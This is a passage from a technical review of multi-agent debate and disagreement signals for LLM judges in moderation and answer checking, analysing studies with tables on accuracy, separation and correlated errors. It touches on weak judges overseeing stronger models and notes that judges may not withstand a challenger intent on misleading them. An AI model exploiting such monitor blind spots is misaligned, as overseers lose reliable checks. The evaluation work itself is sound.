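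Suppose two judges each get 10 of 100 items wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one item and they disagree on 18, so selecting the disagreements catches nine of the first judge's ten errors. If they share six errors, they disagree on only eight items, and selecting those catches only four of the ten. An operator might mistake the shorter queue for a sign that the judges have become more reliable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and computes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. That share is 1 in 19 for the independent judges and 6 in 14 for the others. An operator can compute it only on items with trusted labels.

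With more than two judges, a common signal is vote entropy, which is 0 when all votes agree and 1 when two labels split the votes evenly. If a share *p* of the judges vote "violation", the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Five judges can produce only three values: 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four to one and 0.97 for three to two. The ranking is therefore coarse. Like every signal based on agreement, vote entropy also gives the lowest possible priority to cases where all the judges make the same error. Some systems use the simplest version of the rule and debate only when the agents' first answers differ.

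### A trained selector: iMAD

The signals described so far estimate whether an answer is doubtful. Fan and colleagues instead wanted to select the questions on which debate corrects a wrong answer. When three Gemini 2.0 Flash agents debated every question, they corrected wrong answers on 4.9% to 19.1% of questions, depending on the data set, but also changed right answers to wrong ones on 3.4% to 14.0%.

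iMAD begins with one call to one model. The prompt asks for an answer with step-by-step reasoning, then for an argument against that answer, which the model must supply even if it has no doubts, and then for a final choice with a confidence for each side. A program extracts 41 features from the text. They include the number of hedging words such as "maybe", words of certainty such as "definitely", words of contrast such as "however", the readability and grammatical depth of each part, the length and type of the question, and the stated confidences. In an analysis of which features mattered, those from the self-critique ranked among the most influential. If the counterargument is fluent and the model hedges about its own answer, the selector treats the case as open.

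A small neural network turns the features into a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the system holds a debate when *p* is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two other data sets, one of medical research questions and one of questions about pictures, labeled by whether the single agent's answer was right. The training loss, FocusCal, is a focal loss plus 6 times a confidence penalty plus 5 times the expected calibration error.

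The focal loss is largest when *p* is high and the answer is wrong. It is −(1 − *p*)² log *p* when the answer is right and −2*p*² log(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. A wrong answer with *p* = 0.9 has a loss of 3.7, about eleven times the loss at *p* = 0.5, while a right answer with *p* = 0.1 has a loss of 1.9. Training therefore penalizes the selector more for skipping a needed debate than for holding a needless one.

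The confidence penalty uses another output of the network, *u*, which estimates hesitation. It adds *u*² when the answer is wrong and *p* is above 0.7, and (1 − *u*)² when the answer is right and *p* is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues describe it as a penalty on low uncertainty about wrong answers. The formula as printed does the reverse, because the penalty for a wrong answer with a high *p* shrinks as *u* falls. It seems to make *p* and *u* consistent with each other, whether or not they are right.

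The calibration error is calculated over 15 bands of *p*. On VQA-v2, a set of picture questions, training with one part of the loss gave 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, two parts gave 79.7% or 79.8%, and all three gave 81.3%.

The main results, all with Gemini 2.0 Flash, cover three sets of text questions and three sets of image questions. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

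| Data set | Single agent | Debate on every question | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% (1,945) | 89.8% (7,803) | 90.3% (2,601) |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% (2,245) | 81.0% (8,796) | 81.3% (3,489) |
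| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% (1,720) | 89.4% (6,777) | 90.8% (2,893) |

Fan and colleagues summarise these results as up to 92% fewer tokens and up to 13.5% higher accuracy. The two figures come from different comparisons. The 92% is the saving on MedQA against GroupDebate, a five-agent design that used 16,832 tokens per question. Against the three-agent debate in the table, the saving on MedQA is 68%. The 13.5 is the gain in percentage points over the single agent on GSM8K. The gain on the other five sets is between 2.0 and 5.4 points, and on GSM8K it was 6.1 points with GPT-5 nano and 3.4 with Qwen 3.0.

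The large gain on GSM8K shows that iMAD chose well which questions to debate. It sent 21.9% of the questions to debate, which corrected the answers to 16.2% of all questions and made correct answers wrong for 2.7%. Among the questions it skipped, debate would have made another 11.3% wrong and corrected only 2.9%.

The MedQA results are closer to the invented example. The single agent was wrong on 23.4% of the questions, and the selector sent only about a third of those errors to debate. Full debate would have fixed a minority of the rest, amounting to 4.8% of all questions. On MMLU, the selector missed about as many fixable errors as it caught, which Fan and colleagues attribute to wrong answers that often sounded fluent and confident. A selector that looks for hesitation in the text can miss such errors, as can one that relies on the agent's stated confidence.

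iMAD's highest rate of "beneficial" decisions about whether to hold a debate was 95.9%, on OKVQA. This is only slightly better than the 95.1% that a rule of never debating would have scored. Debate fixes only 4.9% of answers on that dataset, and skipping a debate that would have changed nothing counts as beneficial.

iMAD also does not quite learn what it sets out to learn. Fan and colleagues first tried labels that recorded whether debate had fixed the answer. Only 6–9% of the training cases were fixes, and the same answer could be fixed in one debate and not in the next, so the network learned little. They went back to labels for right and wrong answers, which makes *p* mainly an estimate of whether the answer is right.

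All these tests use question answering, where each item has a known correct option. In content moderation, hedging words might show either that the model is likely to be wrong or that the rule is unclear, and a selector trained on exam questions could not have learned to distinguish the two.

### Selecting by the pattern of disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak tested a selection method on moderation. Five agents, all running on GPT-5.4-Nano, read each post with different instructions. One focuses on harm, one on cultural and situational context, one on the platform's norms, one on free expression and one on the law. Each writes a justification and decides whether to keep or remove the post. The agents do not debate or see what the others wrote.

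The system then checks whether the agents' verdicts agree and whether their reasons are similar. The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five agents reached the same one. To compare the reasons, a language model for sentence similarity converts each justification into a vector, and the system averages the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) over the ten pairs of agents. The reasons count as similar if the average is at least 0.72, a cutoff that Wawer and Chudziak chose on 200 separate posts. Together, the two checks give four possible states. Human disagreement here is the spread of the annotators' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

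| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Posts | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | different | agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | split | 635 | 0.73 |

One post classed as convergent disagreement complains that "these people" are out of touch and are wrecking what "we" built. All five agents noticed the same features: a reference to a group, degrading language and a political context. The agents for harm and community norms voted to remove the post, and those for free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human disagreement was 0.82. The split may come from values or from missing context, since readers can't tell from the sentence who "these people" are.

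The test was to pick out the quarter of the 1,000 posts on which human annotators disagreed most. The posts come from a public 2022 English hate-speech dataset.

| Signal | Model calls per post | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one agent | 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten samples of one agent | 10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy of the five agents | 5 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 10 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
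| Average difference between the five justifications | 5 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four-state method | 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Supervised model | 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The supervised model learned from 200 posts with known human disagreement and used much the same inputs as the four-state method, which needed labels only to set its cutoff. Wawer and Chudziak give no confidence intervals for the AUROC values, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 means little. The lead over vote entropy is more credible because the F1 pattern recurred with other models. The four-state method beat the average difference between justifications by 7 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 9 with MiniMax M3. When all five agents had the same prompt instead of varied instructions, F1 fell to 0.50 and the lead disappeared.

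Human annotators disagreed more about posts in convergent agreement, where the agents reach the same verdict for the same reasons (0.59), than about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons (0.34). The estimate is rough, with only 41 posts in that state, but it fits the evidence on repeated samples, since five copies of one model that give the same reasons may share a blind spot. The theory behind the states suggests instead that convergent agreement marks the safest posts, and Wawer and Chudziak propose it for automatic decisions. Agreement for different reasons looks like a better basis for skipping a debate.

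The study tests how well the method finds posts that annotators disagree on, rather than posts the classifier mislabeled. Annotators can disagree on a post even when the classifier's label matches the majority, and an obvious insult that the classifier passed would not count as a target. The AUROC of 0.72 therefore measures how well the method finds ambiguous cases, and the study does not report how many wrong labels the method would catch.

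The number of posts selected is another difficulty. Fewer than four of the five agents agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a rule that selected every such split would have sent about three quarters of them to debate. The share on a live platform may be lower, because Wawer and Chudziak drew a stratified sample. Selecting only convergent disagreement, where the agents see the same considerations but weigh them differently, would have sent 127 posts. Further argument may add little in these cases, and a person may be the better reviewer. Debate with a challenger who can quote the text looks more promising for divergent disagreement, where the agents read the post in different ways. The study didn't test this, because the agents never answered one another.

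## Does debate improve decisions near the boundary?

When debate leads a system to catch more violations, the judge may have become better at telling violations from harmless cases, or it may only have become more likely to answer "violation". Recall rises in either case, but an operator can get the second effect without debate by lowering the threshold.

### Better discrimination or a moved threshold

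Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two effects. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 1.5 for violations. The distance between the means, called the separation, measures how well the system discriminates between the two groups. The system flags every message that scores above a threshold *t*. Its recall is Φ(1.5 − *t*) and its false-positive rate is Φ(−*t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

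With *t* at 0.98, recall is 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 0.165. If the separation stays at 1.5, raising recall to 0.80 requires lowering *t* to 0.66, which raises the false-positive rate to 0.255. In a stream of 10,000 messages with 100 violations, that change catches 10 more violations and blocks about 900 more harmless messages. A debate that raised recall to 0.80 while keeping the false-positive rate at 0.165 would be more valuable, because it would increase the separation to 1.82. The separation is *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate), where *z* is the inverse of Φ.

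Debate can raise a judge's accuracy by shifting its threshold, even if the judge can tell the two classes apart no better than before. For example, a judge with a separation of 1.5 might have a threshold so high that it catches only 40% of violations. On a test set in which half the messages are violations, it would be right 68% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would raise its accuracy to 77%, so a debate that did only this would show a gain of nine points.

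### A skeptic, an advocate and an expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports enough detail to look for this. The task is to decide whether a supplied text supports a claim, and an unsupported claim counts as a positive. Three agents, all GPT-5.5 Chat, read the same claim and text. The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checks names, quantities and coverage. Each agent judges alone, then reads the others' arguments and judges again, for a total of six calls. Fixed rules combine the final verdicts. The single-agent reference is a different model, GPT-5 mini.

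Ji tested 1,950 claims from six data sets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and ran every claim in all six speaking orders. The table gives the single agent's result first and the panel's second. Ji reports the accuracies, the intervals and the changes in recall, and the other figures are calculated from these. The separations are approximate because Ji counts an abstention as an error.

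| Data set | Accuracy | Difference in points (95% interval) | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims not accepted | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% → 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) | 95.2% → 94.1% | 41.6% → 23.6% | 1.88 → 2.28 |
| Composed (four claims joined) | 48.5% → 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) | 96.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 96.2% | not meaningful |
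| RAGTruth (answers written from retrieved texts) | 63.8% → 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) | 43.9% → 54.6% | 16.3% → 23.1% | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 82.4% → 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | 80.7% → 79.4% | 15.9% → 13.5% | 1.87 → 1.92 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims and sources) | 82.8% → 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 78.1% → 82.2% | 12.5% → 20.5% | 1.93 → 1.75 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% → 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) | 92.6% → 90.9% | 30.0% → 37.1% | 1.97 → 1.66 |

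On RAGTruth, the panel mostly shifted the decision threshold. It caught 11 percentage points more of the unsupported claims but also rejected 7 points more of the supported ones, and its ability to separate the two hardly changed. On VitaminC, the panel accepted many more supported claims with almost no loss in catching unsupported ones, which looks like better discrimination. On Composed, the gain is statistically reliable but has no practical value, because random guessing would also score 50% and both systems reject nearly every claim.

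None of these differences isolates the effect of debate, because the panel also had a newer model. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. The largest gain in the study, on VitaminC, disappeared when Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent, which scored 90.9% to the panel's 85.3%. Ji reports that the panel scored 1.3 points lower, although these scores differ by 5.6 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

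The comparisons within the panel are sounder, since all its agents run on one model. To see whether the second round brought anything new, Ji converted the arguments into vectors and measured how far each second-round argument lay from the first-round ones. The median distance was only 0.068, and 95% were below 0.35. The second round may still have helped, because a short quotation can decide a case while barely changing the argument's vector. In a test on WiCE, agents that could see the earlier round reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not. This is the study's best evidence that the exchange itself helped, though it comes from one data set and has no uncertainty interval.

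The agents also tended to fail on the same claims. Ji measured this with a correlation that is 1 when two agents are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors are unrelated. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 for the advocate and the expert. The skeptic's errors were more independent on the two sets where the panel did worst. Its correlation with the advocate was 0.29 on WiCE and 0.38 on SciFact. But this independence had little effect, because the advocate and the expert could settle a case together. The rules accepted any two matching votes before considering the skeptic's veto.

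Rewriting the agents' instructions did not remove the shared errors. Ji tried seven alternative sets of instructions on 120 new claims, and the panel got 49 claims wrong under the original and every alternative. In 40 of those, it rejected a supported claim. The best alternative raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but only by turning seven abstentions into correct verdicts, and the gain is not significant after correcting for the number of alternatives tested. The panel also leaned towards "unsupported" when the skeptic spoke first and towards "supported" when the advocate did. Accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% across the six speaking orders on SciFact, and varied by 4 points or less on the other sets. Changing the speaking order may therefore move the threshold without the operator knowing.

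Ji also tried selective debate, using a tree-based model to predict where debate would do harm from the first verdict, its confidence and signs of disagreement. Debating only the most promising 5% of WiCE claims changed the difference from −1.95 to +0.58 points, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.92. On 500 claims, that means 25 debates and about three more correct verdicts. The debated claims also moved from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5 Chat, so a single call to the newer model might have done as well. In a separate online test with 50 claims per data set, selection used 24% to 45% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of accuracy, but a sample that small could easily miss a loss.

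### The same model and the same number of calls

A fair baseline uses the same model and as many calls as the debate. For example, when a challenger and a defender each write twice and a judge then decides, the debate takes five calls, so the baseline could ask the judge's model to decide the case five times and take the majority. If the debate beats a single call but not the majority of five, the gain came from repeated calls, not from the arguments. When only selected cases are debated, the five votes should go to those same cases. The baseline's threshold should also be tuned on the same labelled data, or a gain from moving the threshold will again be mistaken for better judgement.

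Even when a debate and its baseline use the same number of model calls, the debate uses somewhat more computation because each later call processes the growing transcript. An evaluator can also count tokens, but comparing a debate only with a single call is not enough.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran this kind of comparison with five copies of one model on seven data sets. The debate followed the design of Du and colleagues, with two rounds of revision, and the majority of the final answers became the debate's answer. The vote took the majority of the first answers, so it needed five calls per question, while the debate needed fifteen. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for debate and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama 3.1-8B, it was 62.0% for a single agent, 69.3% for debate and 72.4% for the vote. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the data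 sets, the vote and one round of debate were within about a point of each other.

Two sets of mathematics questions account for most of the vote's lead. On the other five data sets, the two methods were effectively tied. Debate scored 70.3% and the vote 69.1% with Qwen, while debate scored 64.7% and the vote 66.1% with Llama. In the data set closest to moderation, the task is to pick which of two replies human raters found more helpful and less harmful. Every method with the two small models scored between 44% and 54% on this task, close to guessing, so these results provide little evidence about either debate or the vote.

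Whether voting or debate scored higher also depended on how the answers were extracted. On school mathematics with Qwen, Choi and colleagues got 94.0% for voting and 88.7% for debate when they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. With the extraction rule from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments, voting got 67.0% and debate got 75.3%. Some of the early reported gains from debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

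### Why an exchange may leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible label. If five copies of a model each start with six counts for the right label and four for the wrong one, each gives the right label with probability 6/10. After hearing all five answers, including its own, each copy adds one count to the matching label for each answer.

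On average, three of the five answers are right, so the belief in the right label becomes (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a particular debate, the belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five first answers are right, and falls to 7/15, or 0.47, if only one is. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale from round to round, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

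Voting does help in the same example. A majority of five independent answers, each right with probability 0.6, is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents vote after one exchange instead, this drops to 67.5%. Each agent is still as accurate on average, but the same first-round answers have now influenced all five, so their errors are more correlated and a majority vote cancels fewer of them.

The result assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list, as labels do, and that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears. The second assumption holds for copies of one model that all hear one another but can fail if each hears only its neighbours. The result also assumes that every answer adds exactly one count. This last assumption matters most for reviews of difficult cases, because it means agents count answers and ignore reasons. If an agent quotes the line in which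 the user mentions her fall, the quotation adds no more than the label "violation" alone would.

The data fit the model only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, and on most data sets it is, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, a set of 126 questions. The series also starts at round one, when the debating Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for a single Qwen agent working alone. If that round is the first exchange, as the paper's notation implies, the exchange greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic, and a neutral theory doesn't explain why.

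In one variant, any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. No operator could run this variant, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. It raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. This suggests that the right answer often appears during a debate, though some of these answers will be lucky guesses, and that agents have no reliable way to keep it. The practical versions, which let agents keep or copy the previous majority answer, reached 75% to 76% after five rounds, still below the plain vote.

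### Replies to the argument

Most replies accept the mathematics and try to change the debate so that an assumption no longer holds. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose two changes. The first is to sample more answers than the debate needs and start from the most varied set, which makes the right answer more likely to be included. They found that debate helped more when the first answers differed more, which happened more often on harder data sets. This is mildly encouraging for selective debate. But their proof assumes that a more varied start never lowers the chance of success, which is doubtful with only two labels. If nine in ten sampled answers are "violation" and that label is right, selecting for variety brings a wrong answer into a debate that might have had none.

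The second change gives confident answers more weight. In the example above, if the three right answers count double and the two wrong ones count once, the belief rises from 0.6 to (6 + 6)/(10 + 8), or 0.67. Belief then drifts towards the truth if agents are more confident when they are right. Models often aren't, so Zhu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train agents to state calibrated confidence and use the confidence of others. They report higher accuracy than both plain debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. The condition is harder to meet near a decision boundary, where agents are likely to be similarly confident in right and wrong verdicts.

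*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the same model a private critique that each agent makes after reading the debate. If training makes the critique favour the right answer on average, belief in that answer again rises. Yoa and colleagues compare the martingale result with a different theory of debate, in which an answer that strongly fits the correct reading of a question raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The two accounts make different assumptions about what an agent takes from an answer, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that the martingale result does not cover creative writing, because creative writing has no fixed list of answers. Classification does have such a list, so it is not exempt for that reason.

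Whether debate helps depends mainly on whether something gives right answers more influence than wrong ones. When agents are assigned sides, only the reasons they give can do this. The theorem describes agents that revise their own answers, so it neither predicts nor rules out a gain from assigning sides, which Choi and colleagues did not test.

### Giving way to the majority

Agents that revise their answers can do worse than the neutral theory predicts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compares the majority vote of three agents before and after two rounds of debate, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten combinations. The vote before debate is a useful baseline because it comes from the same agents and the same first answers, although the debate used more calls. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On the MMLU exam questions, it fell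 in seven groups, and the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six groups.

When agents changed an answer, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The risk of switching to a wrong answer was highest for an agent that no other agent agreed with, and fell as more agreed. This resembles conformity in human groups. If only one agent notices a subtle sign of a violation, it may therefore give in to the group and drop the observation that the debate was meant to bring out.

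The size of the effect varies. Scores for groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on every task, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions and five repetitions. The largest losses came from groups with Mistral-7B, a weak model even in 2025. On questions of opinion, the newer models in Qian's study nearly always ended with the option they had started with. Conformity may be a smaller problem for current models, but none of these results covers current models on questions that have right answers. A fixed challenger avoids some of the pressure to conform because its role doesn't allow it to give in.

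### Debating only where agents disagree

The most direct evidence on difficult labels comes from *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026), which is mainly about how to combine two agents' confidences. The study uses 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in 30 pairs, six for each data set. Some pairs have similar abilities, and others combine a strong model with a weak one. Each agent first answers alone and explains its answer. It then reads the other's answer and explanation, and keeps its own answer, adopts the other's or proposes a new one. The instructions ask the agents to cooperate, neither has to oppose the other, and there is no judge.

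The table shows the average change in weighted F1, in percentage points. The baseline is the score of the better single agent in each pair, chosen on separate validation data. The debate score is likewise the better agent's score after the exchange.

| Data set | Debate on every case | Debate only where the first answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −4.82 | −0.16 |
| VAST (an author's stance on a topic) | −6.02 | −2.21 |
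| EZStance (an author's stance on a topic) | −8.20 | −0.64 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | −3.25 | +4.81 |
| MMLU (college exam questions) | +4.37 | +3.14 |

Elahi and colleagues relate the pattern to ambiguity, since exam questions have verifiable answers while stance labels depend more on interpretation. Debating every case differs from debating only disagreements only in cases where both agents gave the same first answer. On hate speech, debating every case scored eight points lower, so debate must have changed many correct labels on which the agents had agreed. Pressure from a majority can't explain that, because each agent had just read an explanation that supported its own answer. Perhaps the instruction to evaluate and decide again was enough to make the agents change their answers.

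The right-hand column applies to systems that already limit debate to uncertain cases. Among the four tasks that depend most on interpretation, it shows one clear gain, 4.81 points on hate speech, which calls for some caution. The models started from F1 scores of only 0.50 to 0.68 on that set. The gain is an average over six pairs, and Elahi and colleagues report significance tests for their confidence measures but not for F1. They also give no F1 results for pairs that combined their first answers without an exchange, so part of the gain may come from having a second model. Without separate figures for recall and false positives, a reader can't tell whether debate made the models better at separating hate speech from other text or moved the threshold to a better place.

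### Ambiguous requests

Some of the largest gains in the literature come from a task in which models must detect ambiguity. In *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) gave models instructions for a robot at a table with coloured blocks and bowls. The instruction "Place a few yellow blocks on the red bowl" is ambiguous because "a few" has no exact number. Others were vague about the object or its position. The model had to either declare the instruction clear or propose a question for the user.

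One model led each debate and proposed an answer, and the other two agreed or objected with reasons. If either objected, the leader made a new proposal, for up to five rounds. The table gives the share of ambiguous instructions that each model recognised.

| Model | Alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |

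Mistral improved greatly, with its score on vague positions rising from 10% to 75%. A follower, acting as challenger, could point out a reading that the leader had missed. The rise is too large to be noise, even though the sample, judging by the scores, was only about 60 instructions.

However, no debate did as well as Gemma alone. Gemma was one of the followers when Mistral led, so the debate may have helped mainly by giving Mistral a better model's objections. An operator with both models would get more correct answers from one call to Gemma than from a debate, which takes at least three calls. Gemma's score fell when it led, perhaps largely because about a third of those debates ended without agreement.

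The test also can't show whether debate made the models better at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones or only more likely to ask a question. Every instruction given to the models was ambiguous, so a system that always asked a question would have scored 100%. Having two followers who are free to object makes a question more likely whether or not the instruction needs one. Davila and colleagues generated a clear version of every ambiguous instruction, for example by replacing "a few" with "two", but they did not report how often debate led to needless questions about the clear versions.

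## When does the judge gain from the challenger?

A critique helps when it contains something the judge would have missed and the judge can tell that the critique is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied both requirements with judges weaker than the models they judged. A proposer answers a problem, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The challenger, called the critic in the paper, runs on the same model as the proposer. It reads the answer and may agree with it. Wrong answers count as positives, so accepting one is a false negative.

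### Results by task and model pair

The judge decided every case in four formats. In the single-judge baseline, it saw only the problem and the proposer's answer. In consultancy, it also read the proposer's defence of the answer. In the third format, it read the answer and one critique. In the fourth, it read a full debate, in which the proposer and challenger exchanged two rounds of speeches after the critique. The proposer's answers were the same in every format, so any difference between formats comes from what else the judge read.

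The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 competition mathematics problems in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026). The table gives macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for correct and for wrong answers.

| Task | Proposer and challenger / judge | Answer alone | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
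|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
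| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes in the eight rows because they compare debate with consultancy. The relevant baseline for a review system is the answer alone, and only four rows show a clear gain over it. The fifth success, gpt-oss on mathematics, disappears because the proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score by 7 points and debate only restored it. The defence lowered all three judges' scores in mathematics. In transcripts from the less capable pairs, judges agreed with wrong answers much more often after reading one-sided advocacy.

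The drop in accepted wrong answers is easiest to see as a share of all wrong answers. The figures below are calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues report for the three pairs that gained on code and puzzles.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: alone / with defence / full debate | Correct answers rejected: alone / with defence / full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% / 49% / 22% | 17% / 1% / 0% |
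| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% / 70% / 47% | 35% / 4% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65% / 61% / 33% | 6% / 5% / 5% |

Debate caught many more wrong answers than consultancy did, with no rise in false alarms. Accepted wrong answers, as a share of all cases, were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower. However, Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers after debate than when it judged unaided. It gained from debate because it stopped rejecting correct answers. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and it seems to have rejected answers it couldn't reproduce until a challenger checked them and agreed. A challenger that must always object could not have agreed.

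### Two objections to the result

A commenter on the forum post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, pointed out that a judge scores higher on macro-F1 by using both labels evenly. A judge tends to accept nearly everything after consultancy, so debate could score higher even if the judges in both settings were guessing.

Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the scores that random guessing would produce. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of one point, compared with the observed gap of 14. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Debate raised it by 14.3 points for that pair, by 14.0 for Gemini and 13.1 for Opus on puzzles, and by about 6 for the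 larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss on mathematics. Plain accuracy rose less, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

Their other measure, Youden's J, is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it is 0 for random guessing at any acceptance rate. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it adds no independent evidence. For the Qwen pair on code, J rose from about 0.35 to 0.62. The separation between the two classes, calculated from the same counts, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. Moving the threshold alone would not change this separation, so the judge became better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

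The commenter's other objection was that a challenger free to agree isn't an adversary, so the format is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is collaborative. The criticism matters a good deal for the original purpose of debate, because the experiment cannot show that a judge would withstand a challenger determined to mislead it. It matters less for an operator reviewing uncertain labels, who still learns something when a challenger that could have agreed objects.

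### A better classifier, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The challenger must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critique instead of just repeating it. The next table, with accuracies calculated from their error counts, covers the five pairs on code and puzzles. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or testing an example.

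| Proposer and challenger / judge | Judge alone | Challenger | Judge after one critique | Judge checked: alone → after one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 91% | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 80% | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 89% | 94% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 67% → 16% |
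| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 77% | 61% → 25% |

In every row the judge ends up close to the challenger, so it gains a lot where the challenger was much better and nothing where it wasn't. A more obvious predictor, whether the proposer model is better at checking answers than at producing them, failed because this was true of every proposer, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

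In one programming problem, the judge caught an error by checking the challenger's claim. The problem asked for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For *n* nodes the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's code rejected only totals below *n*. Working alone, the Qwen3.5-35B judge re-ran the examples in the problem statement and accepted the code. After the challenger pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the code.

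The gpt-oss judge failed to do this on another problem. The challenger correctly said that the program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge made a table of test values and wrote that the program had a special case for *n* = 0, but the program had no such line. The judge accepted the wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.99.

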